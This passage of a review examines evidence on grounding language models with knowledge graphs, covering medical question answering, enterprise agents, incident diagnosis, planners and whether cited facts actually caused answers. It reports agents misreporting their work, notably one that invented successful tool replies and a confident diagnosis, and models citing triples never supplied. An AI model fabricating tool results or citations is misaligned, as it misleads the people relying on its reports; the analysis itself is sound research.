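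The prompt that supplied the graph's facts also told the model to use nothing else, and to admit when the evidence was insufficient. Either the facts or the rule could have removed the unsupported statements. Two of the four arms needed to separate them are missing:

| Answers with unsupported statements | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11 of 78 | not run |
| Model with graph facts | not run | 0 of 78 |

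The rule could have had a large effect even without the graph, as a similar instruction did in Canedo's experiment. An answer of "the evidence is insufficient" contains no unsupported statement about a medicine. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the parts separately, and they do not report how many answers were refusals.

Accuracy rose, which is some indirect evidence that the facts helped too, since it would probably have fallen if the rule had only made the model decline more often. But the questions suited the graph, because the researchers wrote them from the publications they had used to build it, and because a quarter were about the sources of the evidence, which a model alone would struggle to name.

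A count of zero also doesn't mean that the system never makes unsupported statements. If nearly 4% of its answers contained one, a sample of 78 would still include no such answers about 5% of the time. With an average accuracy of 3.05 out of 5, many answers could also be wrong or incomplete without being unsupported. A missing warning could matter as much as an invented one to a parent deciding how to treat a sick child.

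### Real patients and newer models

Questions based on real patients come closer to clinical decisions. *Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 206 people who had abdominal surgery to produce 262 questions about giving fluids before, during and after an operation. Each question used only the information available at that stage. Two clinicians marked the answers from GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models were right 52.7% of the time with a plain prompt, 62.5% with document retrieval and 71.1% with the knowledge graph.

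The graph system's lead of almost nine points over the document system is larger than in the postoperative study, but the two searches were unequal. The graph system found three candidate pieces of text and had a model choose the best, while the document system used the closest passage. The models also received the graph's contents as written summaries, not triples, so the result supports careful preparation and selection of text at least as much as graph structure.

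The clinicians also based the correct answers partly on what later happened to each patient. Using real events makes the test more realistic in one way, but doctors have to decide without knowing what comes next, and a sensible decision can be followed by a bad outcome. The study tested answers about past care, so nobody acted on them.

The models in these studies are much weaker than the best ones of December 2026. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (Bellucci, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used two somewhat newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 research questions, such as how many patients had received a statin in the past year. Both models could query a database of hospital records, with or without SPOKE, a large curated graph of biomedical facts. The questions called for analyses for researchers rather than decisions about a patient's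 care.

A physician and a bioinformatician graded the results from 0 to 2. With the graph, the average score rose from 1.05 to 1.27 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.84 to 1.02 for Claude Opus 4.8. Scores fell on 22 questions for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Claude Opus 4.8, often because of badly built queries or mistakes in matching medical terms.

Claude Opus 4.8 also improved on questions that needed only the hospital records, where the graph's facts should have made little difference. Variation between runs might explain this, or the graders may have guessed which version they were reading, since they could see the queries.

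Bellucci and colleagues ran a second test on links between genes and diseases, scored with an answer key instead of by expert graders. On multiple-choice questions, the graph raised accuracy from 75.2% to 90.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.7% to 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. With the graph, GPT-5.5 corrected 60 of its 76 mistakes but got 14 of its 230 previously correct answers wrong. Accuracy on true-or-false questions did not change. The questions come from earlier work on the same graph, so they suit it well. Even so, the gains show that the null result on MedQA does not hold for every set of public medical facts, as strong models can still lack some of the more obscure ones.

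### How reliable the experts' scores are

Two experts can agree often just by chance, especially if most of the cases are easy. Researchers therefore report kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the prescription study, one pharmacist's unaided decisions matched the senior panel's 84.1% of the time. But most prescriptions were appropriate, so chance alone would produce about 64% agreement, and kappa was only 0.55.

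The experts who judged the models' output agreed with one another much more closely:

| What the experts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations about prescriptions, without inserts | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations about prescriptions, with inserts | 0.81 |
| Postoperative answers, graph alone | 0.75 |
| Postoperative answers, passages | 0.89 |
| Postoperative answers, hybrid | 0.94 |
| Unsupported statements about influenza medicines | 0.76 |

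The three clinicians agreed least on the graph-only postoperative answers, many of which were partly right. When Prabha and colleagues required all three to accept an answer, the graph-only system's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 41.6%, while the hybrid's fell only from 96.8% to 95.6%. The ranking of the systems stayed the same under this stricter rule.

An expert panel can agree on a wrong judgment. Liu and colleagues asked their panel to recheck prescriptions that it had passed but a pharmacist or the model had flagged. The panel reclassified three as inappropriate, raising the total from 62 to 65. This barely changed the comparison between aided and unaided pharmacists, because both had caught all three.

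Raters may be able to identify a system even when its name is hidden. The graph-only postoperative answers were less than half as long as the others. The influenza system used a fixed format that could include sources, which may have revealed which system it was. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, in which three experts rated answers about a German cancer guideline, included a planned check on whether the blinding had worked. Such a check takes little effort, since researchers only have to ask the raters to guess which system wrote each answer.

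Using a model to judge answers costs less than using clinicians but may not measure the same thing. In the postoperative study, Gemini 2.5 Flash also checked the answers, including its own, for hallucinations. It found them in 13.2% of the passage system's answers, although the clinicians had rejected only 5.2%. The model compared each answer with a single reference text, so it may have flagged correct advice that the reference did not mention. An answer can also contain a small false statement and still be acceptable.

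### From better answers to better care

These studies found larger reductions in hallucination than usual. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a review of 44 studies published up to April 2025, reports reductions of 30–50% for retrieval and 25–45% for knowledge graphs. By comparison, package inserts cut the number of prescriptions with hallucinations by 76%, and the influenza system removed every unsupported statement that the specialists had found. Both studies covered a narrow subject, used a hand-prepared source, and scored the output largely against that source. The reductions would probably be smaller in a hospital with a wider range of questions.

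The review's ranges don't show that retrieval from text works better than retrieval from graphs, because they come from different studies with different models, questions and definitions of hallucination. Basu and Huynh considered the studies too varied to combine statistically. Of the 44 studies, only 11 were of high quality and seven were themselves reviews, so some results may count twice. Basu and Huynh also warn that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

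Graphs helped more with factual questions than with questions that required reasoning. The pattern was similar in the prescription study, which used separate records. Errors about single facts almost disappeared, but half of the errors about interactions remained.

The review also reports a figure of 85–95% for systems in which a person checks the output, but describes it as a reduction in hallucinations in one place and as accuracy in another. These are very different claims. For example, a reviewer who raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% has removed only half of the errors.

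The table shows which studies included the free-text arm needed to test the effect of structure, and what else they compared:

| Study | Without the added source | With text | With a graph | What the experts judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, for hallucinations only | Yes, in fixed fields | No | Prescription decisions and the model's statements |
| Prabha and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Answers to patients |
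| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Answers about medicines |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, as written summaries | Answers about past patients |
| Bellucci and colleagues | Yes, with hospital records | No | Yes | Research analyses |

Only two of the five evaluations compared a graph with free text, and their results conflict. Neither held the amount of text and the search method constant, a problem that also makes many general GraphRAG benchmarks hard to interpret.

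None of the five studies measured how using the system affected patients. *Application of knowledge graphs in health management for chronic disease patients* (2026) reviewed 15 systems, not all of which used language models. Twelve were prototypes, three had been through small pilots, and none was in routine use. No study had used a randomised or similar design to test whether a graph improved clinicians' decisions or patients' health.

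Randomised trials can test decisions. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases, 53 with help from a language model and 44 without. The trial did not involve a knowledge graph, but the same design could compare several sources of facts.

Researchers could randomly assign pharmacists to review prescriptions unaided, with a plain model, with a model given the relevant facts as text, or with a model given the same facts as a graph. The prescriptions would have to include known interactions, such as warfarin with ibuprofen, and harmless combinations that look risky. Comparing the groups would show whether the facts or their structure improved decisions. A later trial would have to follow patients to find out whether they benefit, counting serious bleeds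 and patients who went without a safe painkiller because of a false alarm.

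## Business, operations and planning agents

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a database or an ordering system and using what they return. An agent may act on its own output by cancelling a prescription, approving a loan or restarting a server, whereas a pharmacist can override a model's alert before anything happens. The agent can use a knowledge graph as a source of text for its prompt, as a structure to search, or as input to a separate program that makes the decision.

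### An ontology for five industries

In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) compared structured context with ordinary text on 50 business tasks. The tasks covered American financial technology, insurance and healthcare, and Vietnamese banking and insurance. In some tasks, the model had to explain what a term means or identify which regulations apply. In others, it had to interpret a business figure or analyse a situation as someone in a particular role would.

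Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B each did every task three times under four conditions, for 1,800 runs in total:

| Condition | What the model received | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | Basic instructions only | None |
| Flat text | Eight edited paragraphs about the industry | About 2,000 |
| Structured ontology | Roles, concepts and procedures, under headings | 2,800 to 3,200 |
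| Ontology with checking | The same ontology; another step then scored the answer and flagged weak ones | 2,800 to 3,200 |

The ontology has three layers. One describes how each role makes decisions and which figures it watches, another defines the industry's terms, regulations and normal ranges, and the last specifies who hands work to whom and who must approve it. A program wrote all this into the prompt as natural language with headings and named properties, so the experiment compares two ways of laying out mostly English text and provides little evidence about JSON-LD or bare triples.

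Claude Sonnet 4 also acted as judge, scoring answers from 0 to 1. The table shows whether the structured ontology beat no grounding on each measure. The figures are p-values, corrected for multiple comparisons, and those below 0.05 count as significant:

| Measure | What it rewards | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Terms that match the ontology's definitions | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
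| Business figures | Values within the ontology's ranges | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Regulation | Citing the rules that apply | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Role | Matching the role's priorities and style | 0.003 | 0.006 | <0.001 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the score for business figures doubled from 0.37 to 0.74, and the role score rose by 0.27. These gains show that the added information helped. Whether its structure helped depends on the comparison with flat text. These are Claude Sonnet 4's average scores:

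| Industry | Ungrounded | Flat text | Structured ontology | Ontology with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Banking, Vietnam | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Insurance, Vietnam | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Flat text had the highest average and used about a third fewer tokens. It scored at least as well as the structured ontology on every measure except role, though none of these differences was significant. Across all three models and four measures, the ontology significantly beat flat text only once, on role for Gemma (p = 0.006). In 12 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 7% of the time.

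The conditions in the last two columns tested the same prompt, because the checking step did not change any answers, yet their scores for financial technology differ by 0.08. This difference is due to chance, so the gap of 0.06 between flat text and the structured ontology could also be partly noise.

Tuan and Sanyal suggest that an ontology can do harm by displacing what a model already knows, and the same check helps assess this. On one question about security rules for card payments, the score fell from 1.00 without grounding to 0.42 with the ontology. But it was 0.89 in the checking condition, so most of that fall was probably chance. The evidence of harm is stronger for two common insurance terms. The score for "combined ratio" fell from 0.81 to 0.50 and 0.51 in the two ontology conditions, and "persistency" showed a similar drop. Flat text raised both scores, however, so added context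 does not always displace knowledge. Something about the ontology's wording, layout or length seems to have caused the drops.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

The structured prompts were 40% to 60% longer than the flat ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of layout from the effect of length. Each measure was also based on only 15 or 20 tasks, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

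Tuan and Sanyal derived the correct answers from the same ontology they gave the grounded models. A model without it could cite a sound industry figure and still lose points because the figure fell outside the ontology's range. It also lacked the priorities that the ontology assigned to a product manager. The gains over the ungrounded condition therefore partly measure agreement with a document that only the grounded models received. This matters less when comparing text with structure, because the paragraphs came from the same source documents. No human experts checked the scores, and the judge was also one of the models under test.

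Tuan founded the company that develops the platform behind the ontology, so the good result for flat text goes against the company's interest. Tuan and Sanyal point out that their paragraphs were much tidier than the documents a real search would return. That is a fair defence of the ontology, but it also suggests that careful selection and editing matter more than formal structure. Tuan and Sanyal argue too that software can check answers against an ontology, but they had not yet built such a check.

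The structured ontology helped most in the Vietnamese industries, where it raised Claude Sonnet 4's scores by 0.29 and 0.28, compared with an average of 0.12 in the American ones. The other models showed a similar pattern. The tasks were in English, so the likely cause is unfamiliar regulations and figures, which fits the distinction between known and novel facts. The Vietnamese scores also started lower and had more room to rise. Flat text raised scores by 0.30 and 0.27 in the Vietnamese industries and by an average of 0.21 in the American ones, so part of the twofold difference arose because the structured ontology did worse than text on the American tasks.

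A companion study, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), used answers from outside the ontology. Models wrote test cases for business agents, and the researchers counted how many of 125 legal and regulatory requirements the cases covered. With Claude Sonnet 4, coverage was 48% with the structured ontology and 45% with the same content as flat text, but the difference was not significant. The judge rated the cases written from the structured ontology as more specific to the industry (4.77 out of 5, compared with 4.62). Those cases caught 40% of deliberately planted faults, compared with 57% for the cases written from flat text, though this difference was not significant either.

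*AgentOnto* (2026), another business study, reports a larger gain. Its ontology-guided agent analysed public economic and air-quality data with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the best rival system. This study also compared complete systems, so the result does not isolate the ontology's effect.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

The agents in Tuan and Sanyal's experiment wrote answers and took no actions. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *R2A-Sales*, tested whether a model that can apply a rule correctly in an answer also follows it when acting. They paired each question about a sales rule with a conversation of up to six turns that used the same rule, facts and tools. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-32B, and all the material was in Chinese.

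The models applied the rules correctly on 89.9% to 99.1% of the questions but succeeded in only 3.0% to 17.3% of the conversations. In one case, GPT-5 mini correctly distinguished a confirmed tuition fee from unconfirmed future charges. In the matching conversation, the customer asked it to stop selling, but it then offered to check the fee list.

The gap between the two tests overstates how often the models broke rules. An agent also had to bring the conversation to a safe end, so it could fail by running out of turns without breaking any rule. Qin and Zhao also did not establish that every scenario could be completed. Even so, missing facts can't explain the gap, because both tests supplied the same facts. A hospital that only asked an agent whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would not know whether the agent would refuse the prescription.

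Agents can also hallucinate actions. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines agent hallucinations as made-up or mistaken operations and sorts them by whether they occur in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication with other agents. A prescribing agent might report a drug interaction check it never ran, or run the check on the wrong patient. Such an error differs from a false sentence because later steps build on it and it can have real effects before anyone reads the output.

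Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026) describes how an engineer at the company, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, accidentally started an agent without connecting its query tools. The agent wrote queries anyway, invented successful replies full of numbers, and produced a confident diagnosis. This was a single run of an older model. More facts in the prompt would not reliably prevent such an error, but a log kept by separate software would expose it. Qin and Zhao's test uses this kind of log and gives credit only for actions the software has recorded.

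### Finding the cause of a fault

When an online service fails, engineers have to decide which part to repair. The alert often comes from a part other than the faulty one, because faults spread between parts that depend on one another. A graph of these dependencies should help an agent trace the fault back to its source.

Grafana tested this on its own systems with its own product, so the results are not independent. In one incident, a customer put large blocks of data into a field that the log-search system indexes. The index outgrew the servers' memory, the servers kept crashing, and searches slowed down. The alert appeared three steps from the cause. It also coincided with a surge of resource-intensive queries, which looked like the cause but was another effect.

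Claude Opus 4.8 investigated the incident 16 times with the company's knowledge graph and 16 times with only the raw monitoring data. Two other models graded the answers without knowing which were which. Grafana then repeated the test on an incident whose cause appeared only in a log message, outside the graph:

| Incident | Correct with the graph | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Overgrown index | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
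| Slow service named only in a log | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Without the graph, the agent made 16 attempts at the first incident, and in 10 of them it blamed the surge of queries and concluded that nothing needed fixing. With the graph, it typically needed to run 10 queries instead of 19.

The difference in the first incident is far too large to be chance, but the company chose that incident because it expected the graph to help. The 16 runs show how reliably the agent solves that one case, but not how common such cases are. The graph also contained health warnings that software had already computed for each service. The agent may have benefited from those warnings as much as from the links, and no condition gave it the same information in a written summary.

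Grafana concludes from the second incident that the graph is safe to leave on when it cannot help. Sixteen runs are too few to support that conclusion, since the true success rate with the graph could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The company also compared 553 pairs of live investigations and found that agents with the graph generally used less text. But it did not check which answers were correct, and the two agents disagreed in 30% of the pairs.

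*KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a diagnostic system on many more incidents, 300 real failures at the video company Kuaishou. The researchers are from Nankai University and Kuaishou. The system sorts abnormal readings into four types and links them by which can cause which. For example, a surge in traffic can overload a processor, which can then lower the share of requests that succeed. Several agents, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, check these links and name a cause.

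The researchers then removed the causal graph and gave the agents the raw readings, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Without the graph, the system ranked the right service first in 72% of failures, down from 88%, and the right type of failure first in 61%, down from 79%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of whole systems, although the researchers were testing their own product. Removing the graph also removed the expert knowledge it contained about which causes are possible. Nobody tested whether the same knowledge written as sentences would have worked as well.

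In tests, a graph can also contain the answer when a real one would not. Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, audited their own agent on simulated failures. On 19 of them, the agent's F1 for naming the cause was 0.95, compared with 0.68 for an earlier version. When they removed hints about particular types of fault from the prompt, the score fell to 0.70, so most of the improvement had come from the hints. The agent still solved all five cases in which a tool had injected the fault, but the injected fault was itself an entity in the graph, and no entity would be labeled that way in a real outage.

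One advantage of a graph is that it can record that nothing is wrong. In *Causely* (2026), a study of a commercial product, an agent with only raw monitoring data reported an incident when there was no fault. The product's causal model could explicitly return "no active root cause", which gave the agent a reason to stop that an ambiguous empty query result would not have given.

### Leaving the decision to a planner

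A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *L3M+P*, combined one with a knowledge graph and GPT-4o to control a household robot. Each triple in the graph corresponds to a statement in the planner's formal language:

```
Triple:             (laundry_room_light, light_on, true)
Planner statement:  (light_on laundry_room_light)
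```

Suppose someone tells the robot that Jessica has turned off the laundry-room light. GPT-4o should respond by deleting this triple, and a program checks that the update follows the graph's rules. If a user later asks for all the lights to be off, GPT-4o writes the goal:

```
(forall (?a - light) (not (light_on ?a)))
```

This means that no light may be on. A program copies the relevant triples into the planner as the starting situation, and the planner works out the actions. It leaves out the laundry room, because the graph no longer lists that light as on. If the bathroom tap were running and the user wanted it off, the plan would have two steps:

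```
(move_to_room robot living_room bathroom)
(turn_off_faucet bathroom_sink bathroom robot)
```

GPT-4o only translates what people say into updates and goals. The planner chooses the steps, and it can use only actions that the developers have defined, and only when their conditions are met. If the facts were pasted into a prompt instead, GPT-4o would choose the steps itself. It could then name an action the robot cannot perform, or try to turn off the tap from another room.

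The planner still depends on an accurate graph. In one test run, GPT-4o deleted the wrong triple, the one that placed the light in the laundry room. The goal was correct, but the resulting plan included a step for the robot to turn off a light that was already off.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how the accuracy of the updates affected the plans in a simulated household:

| What GPT-4o received for each update | Correct updates | Successful plans |
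|---|---|---|
| No updates, only the original graph | – | 67.5% |
| Whole graph | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Whole graph, with rule check | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Selected facts | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Selected facts, with rule check | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Facts found by matching the description to the graph | 96.0% | 87.5% |
| Matched facts, with rule check | 98.0% | 90.0% |

Selecting the relevant facts helped, and so did the rule check once the prompt no longer contained the whole graph. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the search had missed a fact. In a separate simulator, the robot did much better when people told it about changes than when it relied on its camera. It succeeded at washing dishes in 17 of 20 attempts with spoken updates and in none without them.

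These results do not show that a planner beats a model that decides from facts pasted into its prompt, because GPT-4o never chose the actions. No condition stored the updates as ordinary sentences. The developers had to define every kind of action in advance, which is easier for a household robot than for a bank.

Newer models have weakened one reason for using a planner. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 difficult planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. The model solved fewer tasks when meaningless names replaced meaningful ones, though it stayed competitive. The researchers used a program to check that each plan worked. A developer could likewise let the model propose a plan and use software to reject any step that conflicts with the facts.

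Software can also control the order of steps while the model does the work within each one. In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Canadian bank BMO built a system in which a program follows a graph of a procedure and shows the model only the rules for the current step. It beat the baseline in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) compared a similar kind of control with putting the instructions in the prompt and found the opposite. In insurance conversations, task success averaged 4.78 out of 5 with the prompt alone and 4.42 with the control software. Outside control may help more in long procedures than in short conversations, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

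The best evidence that a graph improves an agent's actions comes from systems in which software uses the graph to narrow a search or check an update. There is much less evidence that a model acts better merely because the facts in its prompt are structured. None of these studies gave an agent the same facts as triples and as sentences and then scored its actions.

For decisions that follow fixed rules, a developer can use a rule engine, a program that applies written rules to the facts. The warfarin case needs only one rule:

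```
refuse(patient, new_drug) if
    takes(patient, drug) and
    bleeding_risk_raised_by(drug, class) and
    member_of(new_drug, class)
```

The model could turn a prescription request into triples, and the engine would reject the ibuprofen whenever the three facts were present, however the request was worded. But if nobody had recorded that Patient 17 takes warfarin, the rule would not apply, and a system that approves requests by default would approve the prescription. A safer system would first check for a complete and recent list of the patient's medicines, and send the case to a pharmacist if there wasn't one.

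## Whether structured facts make an answer interpretable

A rule engine that rejects ibuprofen for a patient can list the three facts that triggered its rule, and the rule would not have applied if any of them had been missing. A language model can produce the same list, but it generates the list by predicting likely tokens, as it does all its text, so the listed facts may not have influenced its answer.

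A useful citation therefore has to meet three conditions:

- **A reader can check it.** The cited triple really is in the material the model received.
- **It supports the answer.** Someone who accepts the cited triples has good reason to accept the answer.
- **It caused the answer.** The model would have answered differently if the triple had been different or absent.

Suppose the triple that identifies ibuprofen as an NSAID is missing from the prompt. The model still answers "no" and cites:

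```
(Patient 17, takes, warfarin)
(warfarin, bleeding risk raised by, NSAID)
(ibuprofen, member of, NSAID)
```

The answer is correct, and the three triples cited for it are true and together support it. But the third triple is not in the hospital's graph. The model made up the citation from what it remembered from training. A pharmacist who trusts the list will think the graph classifies ibuprofen properly, and nobody will add the missing triple. If the drug were new, the model could cite a false triple that looked just as official.

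If the missing triple were restored to the prompt, the same list would meet the first two conditions. It could still fail the third, because a model that learned about the danger in training might answer "no" whatever the prompt contained.

### Whether the cited triples exist

Evidence faithfulness measures only the first condition. It averaged 0.85 in Canedo's comparison of notations, so on average about 15% of the triples cited in an answer were not in the prompt. If each citation had an independent 85% chance of being genuine, all three citations in the warfarin answer would be genuine only 61% of the time. Invented citations probably cluster in certain answers, which would raise that figure.

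The scores varied with the notation:

| Notation | Answer F1 | Evidence faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.58 to 0.59 | 0.907 |
| Prose | 0.58 to 0.59 | 0.902 |
| Cypher | 0.58 to 0.59 | 0.839 |
| RDF/XML | 0.495 | 0.798 |
| Turtle | 0.589 | 0.796 |

Turtle had the most accurate answers of all seven notations but the least faithful citations. One possible reason is that Canedo's samples of Turtle and RDF/XML give relations as codes. A model that cites such a fact in words can mistranslate the code even when its answer is right.

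Cypher at first scored only 0.686 because of an error in the scoring program. Canedo's Cypher gives each entity a short variable, such as `n0` for Sungkyunkwan University and `n1` for South Korea. Some models cited facts using these variables, as in `n0 COUNTRY n1`, but the program accepted only full names and gave them no credit. This affected 144 of the 750 Cypher answers. People would also find these citations hard to understand, so a system that uses Cypher should replace the variables with names before showing anyone the evidence.

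An answer can also easily score well on this measure without helping the reader. A model that copied out all 50 triples would score a perfect 1, but the reader would still not know which ones mattered.

With Canedo's strict prompt, the model lists its evidence after the answer, so the visible list cannot influence the answer. The model may still have used the same triples internally or in hidden reasoning. When Canedo asked for the evidence first, faithfulness rose by 0.028 but F1 fell by 0.021, so better citations are not a sign of better reasoning.

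### Looking inside the model

Citations are only what a model writes about its evidence. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured what happened inside Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from 2023, as it answered 5,000 one-hop questions about films. Each prompt contained about 20 triples, including a path to at least one correct answer, so missing facts probably don't explain the errors.

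When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the head's weights add up to 1. Feed-forward layers then transform the result, and earlier research suggests that these layers store much of the model's parametric knowledge. Li, Han and colleagues devised one score for attention and another for the feed-forward layers.

Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR) compares the attention that goes to the "core" facts with the attention that goes to everything else. The core facts are the triples on the shortest path from the question to the correct answer:

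SSR = 1/(L × H × |A|) × Σ (attention to core facts − attention to the rest)

L is the number of layers, H the number of heads in each layer and |A| the number of tokens in the answer. The sum covers every combination of layer, head and answer token. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures how closely the model's internal state matches the supplied facts while it writes the answer:

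SAS = (1/T) × Σₜ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)

T is again the number of answer tokens, hₜ is the model's internal vector for token t, and gᵢ is its vector for supporting fact i. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Only the best-matching fact counts for each token.

Suppose a tiny model with one layer and two heads has to name the class of drugs that raises warfarin's bleeding risk. It writes "NSAID" as two tokens:

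| Answer token | Head 1: attention to core fact | Head 2: attention to core fact | Best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| AID | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

For the first entry, 0.90 of the attention goes to the core fact and 0.10 elsewhere, a difference of 0.80. The scores are

SSR = (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.70

SAS = (0.50 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.40

Li, Han and colleagues divided the answers at the median of each score, which was 0.727 for SSR and 0.374 for SAS. The example would fall in the group with low SSR and high SAS, where hallucination was rarest. They later repeated the analysis on two-hop questions:

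| SSR | SAS | Hallucinations, one hop | Hallucinations, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

At either level of SSR, answers with high SAS were more often right. SSR was less consistent. Among answers with low SAS, high SSR was associated with half the hallucination rate of low SSR on one-hop questions, but three times the rate on two-hop questions. The word "shortcut" is also questionable, because the core facts are the answer path. A model that concentrates on them in a one-hop question is using the relevant facts.

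An answer counted as a "hallucination" here if it neither matched the answer key exactly nor reached an F1 score of 0.3. A refusal would therefore count as a hallucination, while a list of five one-word names with only one correct could score 0.33 and count as truthful.

Neither score is a good guide to whether a single answer is truthful. The correlation with the truthfulness label was −0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in the label that each score accounts for, about 0.3% for SSR and 2% for SAS. Both correlations are statistically significant mainly because there were 5,000 answers. Their signs fit the other results only if the label was 1 for truthful answers and 0 for hallucinations.

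### The hallucination detector

Li, Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect hallucinations from the two scores. They report its AUC, the probability that it rates a random hallucination as riskier than a random truthful answer. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.834 for Llama 2, compared with 0.691 for the best rival method, and 0.853 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.504. For Llama 2, the classifier caught 52% of the hallucinations, and 56% of its warnings were correct.

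The scores were far more useful together than separately. On Llama 2, SSR alone gave an AUC of 0.550 and SAS alone gave 0.632. Such a large gain from combining them is possible because the effect of one score depends on the other, but it should be independently replicated.

A bigger obstacle to using the detector is that both scores depend on the core facts, which the researchers found by tracing paths to the known correct answer. A hospital doesn't have the correct answer when it asks the question, so it can't find the core facts this way. Tracing paths to the model's own answer might work, but that would be a different measure and would need its own test.

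### Why the scores do not establish a cause

Li, Han and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. A third factor could affect both the scores and the errors. For example, a question about all the films by one director has many correct answers and therefore many core triples. Those triples may receive more attention because there are more of them, and the model may make more mistakes because the list of answers is long.

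An error could also cause low SAS. If the model wrongly writes "statins" instead of "NSAIDs", its internal state may match the supplied facts less well because it is writing a word that isn't in them.

SAS also does not isolate the feed-forward layers, although the paper links it to them. The vectors come from near the end of the model, after many rounds of attention and feed-forward processing.

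The researchers found the same general pattern in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so it isn't specific to Llama 2. These are still small models, and finding the correlation again doesn't show that it is causal. To test that, researchers would have to change the attention or the internal state directly and see whether the answer changed. To attribute the pattern to the triple format, they would also need to test the same facts written as ordinary sentences.

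### Changing a fact to see what happens

A prompt is easier to change than the inside of a model. In Dell'Oro's tests with altered graphs, a false triple sometimes changed the answer. The same method can test whether an answer depends on a triple it cites.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term post-rationalization for when a model arrives at an answer and then finds a source to fit it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) therefore calls a citation faithful only if the source causally influenced the statement, a much stricter standard than Canedo's evidence faithfulness.

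Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with text passages. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and had it cite one after each sentence. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

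The planted words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more.

In one version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time, but it did so 100% of the time in the control, where nothing was planted, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

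The planted words also gave the cartoon passage a little real support, since it already mentioned the Joker. The test shows what changed the citation, but because the answer stayed the same, it doesn't show what produced the answer. The test also didn't use triples, which contain so few words that matching on wording might be even easier.

Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, test whether graph facts affect a model's answers. Their system finds a path between medical concepts in a multiple-choice question, turns the path into text and uses it to help answer the question. They then remove parts of the path and check whether the chosen option changes.

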